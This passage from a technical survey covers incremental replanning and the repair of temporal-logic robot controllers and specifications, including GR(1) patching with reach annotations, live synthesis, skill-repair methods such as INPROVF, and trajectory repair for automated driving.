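Other planners use a general-purpose solver. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a logic that puts time limits on its operators and measures by how much a plan satisfies a formula. They compared Z3, a solver for logical constraints, with two solvers for mixed-integer programs, which represent the task as linear inequalities over whole and real numbers. After they removed one edge from the planned route, Z3 mostly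 needed less than half of its original solving time to find a new plan, while the mixed-integer approach has to recompute most of the solution. They measured each solver's replanning time only against its own original time, though, and the commercial solver Gurobi was generally faster than Z3 on the original problems.

Planning from scratch can be faster than reusing an old plan. In *Revisiting Replanning from Scratch*, Sabbadini, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that, for motion planning without temporal rules, solving each problem independently with a fast planner can be more efficient than updating a dense planning graph. They also found that detecting what has changed can take considerable effort. With temporal rules, a planner that starts over can discard the old search results, but it still needs the rule state.

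### Adding a task on the way

A robot may also receive a new task before it has finished the old one. *Optimal and Dynamic Planning for Markov Decision Processes with Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2014) addresses this case for a service robot whose moves have uncertain outcomes. Its planner minimises the cost of completing both tasks together, taking into account how much of the old one the robot has already done.

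*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) defines what the new plan has to achieve, using LTL on finite traces. Let h be the history so far. A new strategy must guarantee that h followed by the rest of the execution satisfies the original goal, and that the rest alone satisfies the new goal. The algorithm builds an automaton for each goal. It runs the original goal's automaton through h and uses the resulting state as the new initial state, an operation called progression. The new goal's automaton starts at its usual initial state. The algorithm then combines the two automata and computes a strategy that reaches acceptance in both, whatever the environment does. If no such strategy exists, it reports a conflict, and someone has to decide which goal to drop.

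Alternatively, a planner can rewrite the original formula so that it describes only what remains to be done. For the contaminated hospital robot, the remaining rule is:

(¬ward W cleaning) ∧ G(isolation → (¬ward W cleaning))

The second part of the formula is the original rule. The first part is new and contains everything the robot's past adds to that rule. A checker that has no record of the robot's history can test the route "corridor B, ward" against this formula and will correctly reject the route.

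A rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the original, but De Giacomo and colleagues prove that its smallest automaton is never larger than the original's. For every new goal, a planner can either rebuild the automaton from the rewritten formula or store the old automaton and move its initial state. Both approaches take doubly exponential time in the worst case, like ordinary synthesis, but in the researchers' experiments rebuilding was not competitive with reusing the stored automaton.

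### Updates after one history or after any history

A replanned route is one example of a more general problem, which is to replace a system while it is running. Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger (2021), in *Live Synthesis*, illustrate it with a satellite that collects data from base stations on Mars. After receiving a measurement, the satellite must eventually tell the station what to do next. If one station fails, engineers need a new control program that no longer waits for its data. But if the new program simply starts afresh, another station may wait forever for an answer that the old program had yet to send. Finkbeiner and colleagues call such an unfinished requirement an obligation, and consider two kinds of correct update:

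- A *finite-trace* update is correct after one particular history of the old system.
- A *universal* update is correct after every history the old system could have produced.

Changing the route to "corridor B, ward" is a correct finite-trace update for an uncontaminated robot coming from the storeroom, but not for one coming from the isolation room. Because the system may have produced either history, the change is not a correct universal update. The route through the cleaning station is correct for both histories. A universal check lets the hospital approve a detour in advance for use at any time, but some clean robots will be sent to be cleaned again. A finite-trace check allows the shorter route where it is harmless, but its result may no longer hold once the robot has moved on.

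A universal check covers all possible histories, usually infinitely many, by joining the old and new systems into a single model that can switch from one to the other at any point, and then checking that model. For both kinds of update, model checking is PSPACE-complete in the combined length of the old and new specifications, so the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with that length. Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Both problems have the same complexity for ordinary LTL.

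Finkbeiner and colleagues express these requirements in LiveLTL, an extension of LTL. After the update, the old specification creates no new obligations, but the new system must fulfil any that are still open. LiveLTL carries over only obligations that a finite execution can fulfil, such as "eventually answer this station". It treats an open-ended prohibition from the old specification as satisfied from the update onward.

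The hospital's rule is such a prohibition, so under LiveLTL the contaminated robot's ban from the ward lapses when a new controller takes over. Repeating the rule in the new specification doesn't help, because the repeated rule applies only to what happens after the update. The ordinary *until* operator would carry over, but it is too strict for this rule. The general definition in *Live Synthesis* lets engineers choose how to derive the obligation from the history, so they could keep the ban by choosing the rewritten formula for the contaminated robot.

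The experiments covered 21 pairs of old and new specifications. A universal update existed for all nine pairs that described robot tasks, such as a change from visiting places once to patrolling them, and for eight of the other twelve. For the remaining four, an update was possible after some histories but not others. One of these involved an arbiter, a program that gives several clients access to a shared resource. The old arbiter gave each client access in turn, while the new one could give access only on request. If the old arbiter still had to give a client its turn, the new one could not do this without breaking its own rule. Where a universal update existed, taking the old obligations into account added little computing time. In the slowest case, the time rose from 16.3 to 17.2 seconds.

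### When a new controller can take over

The arbiter could still be replaced when no conflicting obligation was open. Several methods for updating discrete-event controllers, which allow or forbid actions in response to events such as a request or an arrival, depend on finding such a moment. Finkbeiner and colleagues, in their review of this work, describe a method by Ghezzi and colleagues in which the new controller takes over once the system reaches a safe state. Another method also proves that the system will reach a state in which the update can happen, and lets the engineer write the hand-over conditions as an LTL formula.

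Under the hospital's rule, *clean* is a safe state, because a clean robot has no unfinished duty. The operator could let a contaminated robot finish its visit to the cleaning station under the old controller and switch afterwards. But if the update is needed because the old controller cannot get around the closed corridor, the robot will never reach *clean*, and the update will never happen. In that case, the new controller has to take over with *contaminated* as its starting state.

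An operator can track open obligations by running an obligation monitor alongside the old controller. Finkbeiner and colleagues derive this automaton from the old specification, and each of its states lists what a new controller would have to fulfil if it took over at that point. Because the monitor follows LiveLTL, its list would omit the contaminated robot's ban from the ward, so the hospital would also have to pass on the state of that rule's own automaton.

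## Patching a reactive robot controller together with its proof

A delivery robot that shares lifts and corridors with people needs a controller that reacts to them. Engineers can synthesise one from a GR(1) specification, but if staff later lock a door, the controller may no longer work, and computing a new one from scratch can take minutes.

*Backtracking temporal logic synthesis for uncertain environments* (Livingston, Murray and Burdick, 2012) proposed repairing the controller only near the change. The method relies on some states being physically closer to the locked door than others. It runs full GR(1) synthesis on a small part of the map and inserts the result into the old controller. *Patching task-level robot controllers based on a local µ-calculus formula* (2013) replaced the local synthesis with a simpler computation. In Livingston's thesis, the controller also includes a set of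 numbers that prove it correct, and every patch updates them.

### The game between the robot and its surroundings

A GR(1) formula has this form:

(G ρₑ ∧ GF e₁ ∧ … ∧ GF eₘ) → (G ρₛ ∧ GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)

The left side contains the environment assumptions. The rule ρₑ limits how the environment can change from one step to the next, and each environment goal e is a condition that holds infinitely often. On the right, ρₛ limits the robot's moves, and each g is a goal the robot must reach infinitely often.

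Both ρₑ and ρₛ can refer only to the current step and the next, so a rule about earlier events needs an extra variable that the transition rules switch on and off. For the ban on entering the ward before cleaning, this variable is "contaminated". Adding it makes the rule's state part of the game state, so a patch can't lose that state, as a carelessly designed route planner can.

At each step of the synthesis game, the environment first sets its variables, such as whether the lift is busy, and the robot then chooses its move. A winning controller is a strategy automaton, a finite graph in which each node represents a complete game state and has one outgoing edge for every environment move that ρₑ allows. Every edge satisfies ρₛ. Several nodes can represent the same game state, because the robot's next move also depends on which goal it is pursuing.

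Suppose a hospital robot repeatedly collects medicine at the pharmacy (goal 1) and delivers it to the ward (goal 2). On the way to the ward it passes through the north hall, the east hall, the south hall, the lift lobby and the lift, and it returns down a ramp. The robot may enter the lift only when nobody else is using it, so the controller keeps the robot in the lobby while the lift is busy. The only environment goal is that the lift is free infinitely often.

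### Numbers that prove progress

Because every edge obeys ρₛ, the controller cannot break a transition rule. It could still drive the robot round the halls forever without reaching the ward. To rule this out, Livingston gives each node a pair of numbers (i, d), called a reach annotation. The number i is the index of the goal that the robot is pursuing, and d measures how far it still has to go. A valid annotation satisfies four conditions:

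- d is 0 exactly when the node's state satisfies goal i.
- If d is positive, every next node has the same i and a value of d that is no higher.
- Consecutive nodes can share the same positive d only if one environment goal is false at all of them.
- When d is 0, i moves on to the next goal in a fixed cyclic order, and may skip goals that the current state also satisfies.

In the hospital, the north hall has the pair (2, 6), the east hall (2, 5) and the south hall (2, 4). The lobby has (2, 3) when the lift is free and (2, 2) when it is busy. The lift has (2, 1) and the ward (2, 0). While the robot waits for a busy lift, d stays at 2, which is acceptable because "the lift is free" is false the whole time.

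Livingston's Theorem 3 states that a strategy automaton with a valid annotation satisfies its specification. In any execution, i either keeps changing or eventually stops. If i keeps changing, it cycles through the list of goals forever and passes each goal only once the robot has reached it, so the robot reaches every goal infinitely often. If i stops changing, d must eventually stop changing too, because a whole number that never rises can fall only finitely many times. If d settles at a positive value, some environment goal stays false forever, so an assumption has failed and the formula is true regardless of what the robot does. If d settles at 0, every state from then on satisfies all the goals at once.

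The numbers also rule out the circular support that let two network switches in a loop keep the label "arrives". With a reach annotation and no failing assumption, each switch would need a higher number than the other, which is impossible.

The annotation is a certificate that anyone can check by testing the four conditions on the finished graph, without solving the game again or trusting the program that built the controller. Checking takes much less work than synthesis. Producing the annotation takes little extra computation, because its numbers come from sets that synthesis already computes.

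Livingston states that an algorithm can construct an annotated version of a correct controller that lacks an annotation in time O(n(|V| + |E|)), where n is the number of goals and |V| and |E| are the numbers of nodes and edges. The printed proof sets d to 1 at every node short of its goal, which breaks the third condition whenever the robot takes two such steps in a row without a failing environment goal. The bound still holds if the algorithm instead groups nodes that can reach each other and numbers the groups in the order the robot passes through them.

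A valid annotation doesn't guarantee that the robot ever delivers anything. A GR(1) formula is true whenever an assumption fails, so a controller can satisfy it by making an assumption fail. Livingston gives the example of a robot that blocks a doorway so the door can never close, when the specification assumes that it will keep closing. The annotation of such a controller is valid, with d staying constant forever. A patch can introduce this behaviour, and whoever approved the original controller would probably reject the result.

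### Which changes need a patch

A change to ρₑ or ρₛ can invalidate a node of the automaton in only two ways. Either the environment gains a move for which the node has no edge, or the new rules forbid a move that the controller makes there. In the hospital, the environment gains a move if the specification assumed that nobody leaves trolleys in the north hall and staff start leaving them there. If the door between the east and south halls is locked, the new rules forbid the controller's move from the east hall.

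All other changes to the transition rules are harmless. If the environment loses a move, the automaton has an edge it never uses. If the robot gains a move, the controller can ignore it. Changes at states the automaton never visits don't matter either, so a controller that keeps the robot in one room still works after the rules change in another. A program can find the affected nodes just by comparing each node with the new rules.

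Even when the rules stay the same, a robot may end up somewhere unexpected, for instance because someone has pushed it. Dathathri, Livingston and Murray show in *Identifying and exploiting tolerance to unexpected jumps in synthesized strategies* that the controller can often continue without a patch. It must have a node for the robot's new state, and that node must be reachable in some execution where the environment obeys its rules. Each jump must also obey ρₛ, and there can be only finitely many jumps. The execution then still satisfies the original formula, because ρₛ concerns only consecutive steps and a finite number of interruptions cannot stop the robot from reaching its goals infinitely often. For example, the medicine robot can carry on if someone pushes it from the east hall back to the north hall, but pushing it into the ward while it is contaminated breaks ρₛ, and the guarantee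 is lost.

### Building the patch

The user or a program first chooses a neighbourhood, a set of game states around the change that includes all the affected ones. For each goal i whose nodes are affected, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It collects the entry states, where the robot can come into the neighbourhood while pursuing goal i. If the robot is already inside, its current state also counts as an entry.
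2. It finds b, the lowest value of d among the affected nodes and the entry nodes.
3. It collects the exit states, from which the old controller leaves the neighbourhood with a value of d below b.
4. It computes a local controller that takes the robot from every entry state to some exit state under the new rules.
5. It replaces the old nodes for goal i in the neighbourhood with this local controller and reconnects the edges.

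Step 4 is a reachability game, in which the robot only has to get to a target once. The solver works backwards from the exits. Let Pre(Y) be the set of states from which the robot can answer every allowed environment move with an allowed move of its own that leads into Y. The solver computes

µY. ⋁ⱼ νX. (Exit ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬eⱼ ∧ Pre(X)))

This is a formula of the µ-calculus, a logic that describes repeated computations on sets of states. The outer µ denotes a least fixed point. The solver starts with no states and adds more until nothing changes, so the robot needs only finitely many steps of progress from any state in the result. The inner ν denotes a greatest fixed point and lets the robot wait as long as the environment goal eⱼ stays false. Full GR(1) synthesis has another loop around this one, since the robot must be able to continue from each goal to the next. The local game doesn't need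 that loop, and the solver can confine the game to the neighbourhood.

The numbers determine where the robot may leave the patch. Suppose a patch took the robot from the east hall back to the north hall. The old controller would then send it to the east hall again, and it would keep moving between the two halls without breaking a transition rule. The algorithm excludes this patch because the north hall has a higher number than the east hall.

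### A patch in the hospital

After staff lock the door between the east and south halls, the robot can still get from one to the other through the laundry. The neighbourhood consists of these three places. The east hall is both the affected place and the only entry, so b = 5. The south hall is the only exit, with d = 4. The local controller takes the robot from the east hall through the laundry to the south hall, and its own annotation decreases from 2 to 1 to 0.

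These numbers don't fit into the old annotation. The path now has three nodes between the north hall, which has 6, and the lobby, which has 3, but only 5 and 4 are free. The algorithm therefore spreads out the old numbers for goal 2 by multiplying them by α, the smallest positive whole number for which α(b − a) > c, where a is the highest number among the exits and c is the highest number in the patch. Here 3 × (5 − 4) > 2, so α is 3. The algorithm then adds αa, which is 12, to each number in the patch.

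| Place | Before | Within the patch | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| pharmacy | (1, 0) | – | (1, 0) |
| north hall | (2, 6) | – | (2, 18) |
| east hall | (2, 5) | 2 | (2, 14) |
| laundry | – | 1 | (2, 13) |
| south hall | (2, 4) | 0 | (2, 12) |
| lift lobby, lift free | (2, 3) | – | (2, 9) |
| lift lobby, lift busy | (2, 2) | – | (2, 6) |
| lift | (2, 1) | – | (2, 3) |
| ward | (2, 0) | – | (2, 0) |
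| ramp | (1, 1) | – | (1, 1) |

The new numbers fall at every step from the north hall to the ward, except while the robot waits for the lift. According to Livingston's Theorem 12, the patched automaton and its new annotation are valid for the changed specification, so by Theorem 3 the controller is correct. The next patch can start from this annotation.

The algorithm as printed adds a, instead of αa, to the numbers in the patch. In this example, the south hall would get 4 and the lobby after it 9, so the number would rise from one to the next. The controller would still be correct, but the annotation would no longer prove it. A later patch that used these numbers to choose its exits could also send the robot round in a loop. A separate program that checks the four conditions would catch this mistake.

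The robot behaves exactly as before outside the neighbourhood, so whoever approved the original controller only has to review the new behaviour inside it, as with a locally revised route.

If a neighbourhood also contains a place where the robot completes a goal, the patch has to take the robot through that goal before it leaves the neighbourhood. The algorithm therefore solves a chain of reachability games, starting with the one nearest the exit and working backwards. If the neighbourhood contains such a place for every goal, the algorithm stops patching and computes a new controller. Livingston omits the proof for this extension because it closely resembles the others.

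### How much time patching saves

In the first set of experiments, the robot moved on grids of 32 × 32 cells with five goals. Two moving obstacles each stayed within a 3 × 3 area and, by assumption, returned to its centre infinitely often. After computing a controller, Livingston blocked one more cell that the robot could visit, other than its starting cell or a goal. The patching program first tried a 3 × 3 neighbourhood (radius one) and enlarged it until it found a patch, up to a limit of 11 × 11 cells (radius five). Livingston timed patching and full resynthesis separately for the same change.

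The second set used random graphs of 200 points on a plane, with connections between points up to 4 units apart. The environment could temporarily close some of the points, and the change permanently removed one more point.

| Setting | Difficulty | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, share of cells blocked | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 52 / 16 / 71 |
| Random graph, points the environment can close | 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 / 50 | 70 / 82 / 65 / 78 / 75 |

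The thesis presents the times only as plots, which don't support a precise speed-up like those measured for network updates. For the grids, the axes extend to 160 seconds for resynthesis and 100 seconds for patching, and for the random graphs, they extend to 10 and 6 seconds. Patching was faster on average in both settings, with an average ratio of patching time to resynthesis time below 1 at every level of difficulty. Livingston notes that patching can fail at every radius tried, but doesn't report how often it did.

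*Patching task-level robot controllers based on a local µ-calculus formula* also demonstrates the method on a physical robot with a surveillance task on a flat area. This shows that the method can run on hardware, but it covers only one task. Livingston acknowledges that the field has produced very few meaningful physical experiments and that most proposed methods rely on strong assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of the robot's position.

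### Adding and removing goals during operation

The robot's task can change as well as the building. Livingston and Murray (2014), in *Hot-swapping robot task goals in reactive formal synthesis*, describe how to add and remove goals while the controller is running. These changes are less urgent than a locked door, which the robot must deal with before it next reaches the east hall. A new goal requires the robot to visit a place infinitely often, and no finite delay violates that requirement, so the old controller can keep running while a computer prepares the patch.

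To add a goal, the algorithm finds the existing goal closest to the new one. It then replaces the controller's path from that goal to the following one with two paths, one to the new goal and one onward from there, and solves a reachability game to find each. If the medicine robot also has to visit a laboratory near the pharmacy, the algorithm replaces the path from the pharmacy to the ward with a path from the pharmacy to the laboratory and another from the laboratory to the ward. The measure of distance only affects where the new goal goes in the cycle. A poor measure may make the robot travel further or leave a game without a solution, but any patch the algorithm returns is correct.

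Removing a goal needs no patch, because a robot that keeps returning to three places forever also keeps returning to any two of them. Deleting the detour is still useful, since a controller that gains and loses many goals would otherwise keep growing. The algorithm connects the goals before and after the deleted one with a new path. This never fails, because the old controller already had a way from one to the other.

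Patching in a new goal can fail even if another controller could meet all the goals. Livingston proves this with a robot that starts at a fork. It must keep visiting a place that satisfies its only goal, and each branch has one such place. The controller sends the robot down the left branch, from which it can't return. Someone then adds a goal on the right branch. Once the robot has gone left, no controller can reach the new goal. If it is still at the fork, a new controller could take it right and meet both goals, but the patch keeps the original choice of branch and fails.

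To measure the time saved, Livingston started with one goal on a 32 × 32 grid and added nine more, one at a time. This test had 10 trials with one moving obstacle and 33 with two, and a similar test on random graphs had 300. These results also appear as plots. Livingston and Murray describe the running times as favourable compared with starting from scratch.

### Limits of local patches

Patching can also fail when a working controller exists. If a door is locked and the only detour leaves the neighbourhood, the local game has no solution. The program can then try a larger neighbourhood, but several failed attempts followed by a full resynthesis take longer than resynthesis alone. Livingston's algorithms don't check in advance whether the new specification has any solution, because that can take almost as long as a full synthesis. The user therefore can't tell from a failed patch whether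 to enlarge the neighbourhood, compute a new controller or change the task. Sometimes the robot lacks a skill that the task now requires. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a repair method that suggests new skills for the robot.

The algorithms also don't cover changes to the environment goals. Adding a goal needs no patch, because a controller that satisfies its specification under weaker assumptions also satisfies it under stronger ones, but removing one can invalidate the controller. If the hospital can no longer assume that the lift keeps becoming free, the robot may wait in the lobby forever, and nothing justifies the constant number there any more. The hospital would then need another method or a new synthesis.

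Patches can make the robot's routes worse over time. The local game ignores how efficient a route is, and the controller doesn't respond when the robot gains a move. When staff unlock the door, the medicine robot keeps going through the laundry, because the patch is now part of the controller and isn't marked as temporary. After many such changes, the robot may follow several detours around obstacles that are no longer there, while the annotation remains valid. Livingston leaves tracking and removing old patches to future work.

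A local patch may change more than necessary. In *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games via a Graph Quotientation*, Calamoneri, Gaillard and colleagues study how to make a broken strategy work again by changing its choice at the fewest possible states, which would suit a reviewer who wants to see as few new decisions as possible. For reachability games, an algorithm can compute a completely new winning strategy in polynomial time, but deciding whether a given number of changes is enough is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Calamoneri and colleagues shrink the problem by merging states that a single changed choice would repair together. They prove that a smallest repair of the reduced game yields a smallest repair of the original. In their experiments, the reduction made the repair algorithms faster and helped the approximate ones find repairs closer to the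 minimum size.

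## Robot skills: repair after an assumption about the world fails

A local patch only rearranges moves the robot can already make, so it can't help when the task requires an action the robot lacks. Meng and Kress-Gazit give the example of a factory robot that has to drive from the assembly area to the loading area without ever being in the same region as an obstacle. An aisle and a walkway connect the two areas. The obstacle is in the walkway, and the specification assumes that it stays there. The robot's only action for getting across, called *move₁*, goes through the aisle. As the robot is about to leave the assembly area, the obstacle moves into the aisle. The walkway is now free, but the robot has no action that uses it.

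When an assumption about the world fails, Hadas Kress-Gazit's group at Cornell University repairs the task by giving the robot new skills. Other researchers change the specification until the robot's existing skills are enough. In both cases the repaired version can pass its check, but passing no longer proves the same thing as it did before the repair.

### How a specification describes a skill

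A skill is an action with its own low-level controller, such as driving through the aisle or picking up a cup. Its description lists preconditions (the states in which it can start), intermediate states and postconditions (the states in which it can end). For example, *move₁* starts in the assembly area, passes through the aisle and ends in the loading area.

Earlier descriptions of robot skills often left out the intermediate states. In *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks*, Pacheck and Kress-Gazit (2022) give the example of a table-setting robot that must not carry drinks over electronics. If the description includes only the glass's start and end positions, a movement that carries it over a phone can pass the check. They find the intermediate states by running each skill several times and recording what happens.

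In a GR(1) specification, the preconditions become rules for the robot, and the effects become assumptions about the environment. The robot chooses the skill, and the world determines the result:

G((move₁ ∧ robot in assembly) → X robot in aisle)

G((move₁ ∧ robot in aisle) → X robot in loading)

If a skill can end in several ways, the right-hand side lists all of them, and the controller must handle each one. "Driving through the aisle leads to the loading area" is therefore an assumption, just like "the obstacle stays where it is".

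### Detecting the failure and relaxing the assumption

Meng and Kress-Gazit's monitor takes the state before a change, the active skill and the state afterwards, and a solver checks whether these satisfy every safety assumption. When the obstacle moves, the assumption that it stays in the walkway fails, so the original GR(1) guarantee no longer applies. The monitor covers only safety assumptions, so it could not detect a failure of the assumption that the lift keeps becoming free.

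The program interrupts the skill and replaces the failed assumption ψ with ψ ∨ r, where r describes exactly what happened: the robot was in the assembly area, *move₁* was active, and the obstacle went from the walkway to the aisle. It then makes the current state the new initial state, so a fact about the past, such as "contaminated", is kept only if that state includes it. If the existing skills are still enough, the program computes a new controller and the robot continues. Otherwise, the program looks for new skills.

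The relaxed assumption allows only the one move that the monitor observed and otherwise still requires the obstacle to stay in place. If someone pushes the obstacle back into the walkway while the robot is crossing it, the two are in the same region. This breaks the robot's safety rule, and no new skill can repair a violation that has already happened.

### Searching for a new skill

The search starts from the winning states, those from which the robot can complete the task whatever the environment does. It then makes two kinds of random edit to the descriptions of existing skills:

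- It takes a step that leads to a winning state and lets it start from a state that was not winning.
- It takes a step that starts and ends outside the winning states and redirects it to a winning one.

After each edit, the program recomputes the winning states and stops when the task is achievable. In the factory, it copies *move₁* and replaces the aisle with the walkway. The result is *move₂*, which leads from the assembly area through the walkway to the loading area.

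So far *move₂* is only a description, and the robot may be unable to carry it out. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit test whether it can before adding a skill. Their program trains a small neural network to generate movements that follow the new description and stay close to the original skill. It then samples movements and requires at least 90% of them to satisfy the description. For a robot arm, it also checks that suitable joint angles exist and that the arm doesn't hit the robot's own body.

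In one demonstration, a two-armed Baxter robot had to move a block from one side of a table to the other and back without passing over a phone in the middle. The first suggestion was to move the block around the back of the table. The block could follow this path, but the robot's arm would have hit its torso. The program prohibited the two steps through the back region and searched again. The next suggestion was to move the block around the front, and the robot carried it out.

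Synthesis assumes that the new skill always works as described, which the 90% threshold does not establish. If the skill worked in exactly 90% of attempts and each attempt were independent, ten attempts in a row would all succeed only about 35% of the time.

### Three repairs during one run

Pacheck and Kress-Gazit repair tasks before the robot starts, while Meng and Kress-Gazit repair them during execution and use a motion planner to test the suggested skills. Their robot had to carry a cup to a loading table when it was empty and to an assembly table when it was full. Meng and Kress-Gazit broke three assumptions in a single run.

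| What happened | New skills | Time to find them | Time to compute a new controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stone appeared where the robot was going to put a block | put the block where the stone had been | 16 s | 1.1 s |
| The full cup became empty on the way to the assembly table | drive back to the loading area in two stages | 10.7 s | 1.4 s |
| A cone moved into the robot's path | one detour to the assembly table and a different one back, the second in two stages | 95 s | 2.6 s |

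Relaxing the assumption took at most half a second each time, so the search accounted for most of the delay. Because the search is random, its results vary. In another run of the second case, the search took 38 seconds but found a single skill that drove the robot straight back.

The robot recovered all three times. The method can't help if the low-level controllers are unreliable, since a new description doesn't make the wheels or sensors more accurate.

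### INPROVF: a language model proposes, a solver decides

The random search becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *INPROVF*, replace it with a language model, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, and keep a formal check on its answers. The system works in four steps:

1. The language model translates the symbols and the controller's behaviour into plain English. This happens once for each workspace, before anything goes wrong.
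2. The model receives these descriptions, the existing skills, the main task rules and the failed assumption, and proposes new skills in a fixed format.
3. A parser checks the format. A GR(1) solver then adds the skills to the full specification, relaxes the failed assumption and checks whether a winning controller exists.
4. If the proposal fails, the system explains why in English and the model tries again, for up to five rounds of feedback.

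The solver produces the explanation by computing a counterstrategy, a way for the environment to stop the robot from completing its task. A state where the robot has no legal move indicates a broken safety rule, and a loop it can't leave indicates a goal it never reaches. In the cup task, one proposal would have driven the robot into the cone, and another would never have returned the empty cup to the loading table. In each case, the feedback included the specific rule or goal that the proposal failed to satisfy.

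Meng and colleagues tested 12 violations, three in each of four workspaces: the factory, a larger version of it, an apartment where a robot does laundry, and an emergency room patrolled by a swarm of robots. They ran each version of INPROVF three times per violation, for a total of 36 runs per version.

| Version | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| INPROVF | 35 of 36 (97.22%) |
| Without feedback from the solver | 26 of 36 (72.22%) |
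| Without the English descriptions | 20 of 36 (55.56%) |

In the small factory, with 37 variables, INPROVF took an average of 92 seconds and the purely symbolic method took 144. In the three larger workspaces, with 64 to 79 variables, the symbolic method never finished within the 3,000-second limit, while INPROVF failed in only one run, when a folding table in the apartment stopped working. Without a time limit, the symbolic method ran out of memory after more than five hours on one of the larger problems.

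The factory times exclude the translation into English, which took another 82 seconds on average. INPROVF therefore needed more computing time in total for a single violation, although the robot only has to wait for the later steps. Meng and colleagues caution that the comparison may be unfair, because the symbolic program was unoptimised and ran on ordinary processors, while the language model ran on heavily optimised graphics hardware. The failures on large problems are stronger evidence than the difference in running time.

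The solver normally rejects a bad proposal, so the only consequence is another attempt. But the solver treats a new skill's stated effects as assumptions. If the model proposes a skill that lifts a cloth from behind a locked door, and no rule mentions the door, the proposal can pass. INPROVF's verification step has no physical test like the one for the Baxter's arm. In principle, a proposal could even pass because it is contradictory. If a skill's stated effects leave a cup on two tables at once, and another assumption allows an object to be in only one place, using the skill violates the assumptions, which makes the formula true. The realizability check alone wouldn't catch this.

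### Changing the specification instead

Pacheck, James and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations*, point out that most methods for repairing an impossible task restrict the environment or change the robot's goals. Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, start from a specification the robot cannot satisfy and look for the closest one it can. They represent the specification as an automaton whose edges carry conditions, such as "the robot is at the cleaning station". A revision may only delete conditions, and the best one deletes the fewest.

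Finding the smallest revision is NP-complete. It is hard because deleting one condition can make several moves legal, so the number of deletions a route requires is not the sum of the numbers its steps require. Kim and colleagues offer a faster method, based on Dijkstra's algorithm, that stores only one set of deletions for each state. Suppose one way to reach a state requires deleting conditions 1 and 2, and another requires deleting 1 and 3. The method keeps whichever it found first. If it keeps 1 and 2, and the rest of the route requires deleting 3 and 4, it returns four deletions although three would have been enough. It always finds a valid revision if there is one, and in most of their tests it found the smallest.

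The smallest revision can still be bad. Suppose a contaminated hospital robot has to get to the ward but can't reach the cleaning station. Deleting the condition "cleaning" from the edge from *contaminated* to *clean* makes the task possible, but any step now counts as cleaning. LTL-D*, the route planner that minimises violations, might choose the same trip, but it would record a penalty. After the revision, the trip passes the check with no penalty, and so do later trips that skip the cleaning.

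Mallozzi, Incer and colleagues (2022), in *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning*, write a mission as a contract, a pair of assumptions and guarantees. In their example, a shop robot must greet customers in the same step as it detects them, on the assumption that customers keep arriving. The only greeting component in the library of ready-made components greets them one step later. The tool computes the smallest change that lets the mission use this component, and the repaired contract requires a greeting one step after detection. Its new assumptions also include a condition on the robot's own greetings, which a designer who reads only the guarantee would miss.

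The tool can instead leave the mission unchanged and work out what a missing component would have to do. If the designer states no preference, it changes the mission whenever the library covers at least 80% of the location, sensor and action types in the mission. That percentage measures shared vocabulary, not whether the customer would accept the change.

### What each repair guarantees

Contracts also provide a test for whether one guarantee can replace another. According to Mallozzi and colleagues, a new contract refines an old one if it works in every environment the old one allowed and permits no behaviour the old one ruled out. The table applies this test to possible repairs of the factory task and to the greeting robot. The original guarantee for the factory task was that the robot reaches the loading area and never shares a region with the obstacle, provided the obstacle stays still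 and *move₁* works.

| Repair | New guarantee | Can it replace the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Relax the assumption and keep the old skills | the same result, even if the obstacle makes the observed move | yes, from the current state onward |
| Relax the assumption and add *move₂* | the same result, provided that *move₂* also works | no, it needs a new assumption |
| Assume that the obstacle keeps leaving the aisle | the same result, provided that the aisle keeps becoming free | no, it needs a new assumption |
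| Delete the ban on sharing the aisle | the robot reaches the loading area, perhaps after meeting the obstacle | no, it permits more |
| Let the shop robot greet a step later | a greeting after the customer has been noticed | no, it permits a delay |

The guarantee applies only when the assumption holds, so weakening the assumption, as in the first row, extends the guarantee to more situations. This repair isn't available in the factory because the old skills can't get the robot past the obstacle.

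The third row shows an earlier approach that Meng and Kress-Gazit contrast with their own. The user adds the assumption, and the robot waits until the obstacle leaves. If the obstacle never leaves, the robot can wait forever without violating the specification.

Adding *move₂* leaves the goals and safety rules unchanged, so a reviewer can concentrate on the new skill. Tests can show how reliably the robot drives through the walkway, but not whether the person who accepted the original would have allowed a robot there. That person never had to decide, because *move₁* was the only way across.

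## Automated driving: repairing a trajectory that would break a traffic rule

A car approaching a stop line may have three seconds to repair its plan, while a hospital robot can wait in a corridor for a minute and a half as a program searches for a new skill. The car's planner replaces its trajectory, a list of future positions and speeds, at least once a second, so no person can approve each one. The rules come from traffic law, so a repair may change the trajectory but not the specification.

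Automated vehicles commonly violate traffic rules. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a legal monitor that ran on 20 automated vehicles at a Chinese driving competition, with virtual traffic added to real roads. More than half of the vehicles failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crossings.

The usual response to a predicted violation is to plan a new trajectory from scratch. Lin, Xing and colleagues instead keep the planned trajectory up to the last point from which the vehicle can still obey the traffic rules, and replace only the rest (*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, 2025).

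### Rules with distances and durations

*ScenicRules* (2026) describes signal temporal logic (STL) as an extension of LTL with real-time and real-valued constraints. STL can express conditions such as "for three seconds" or "within two metres", which plain LTL cannot express directly. Its basic statements are inequalities over measured quantities, and its operators can have time bounds. For example, F[0,3](speed < 0.5) means the speed falls below 0.5 m/s within three seconds.

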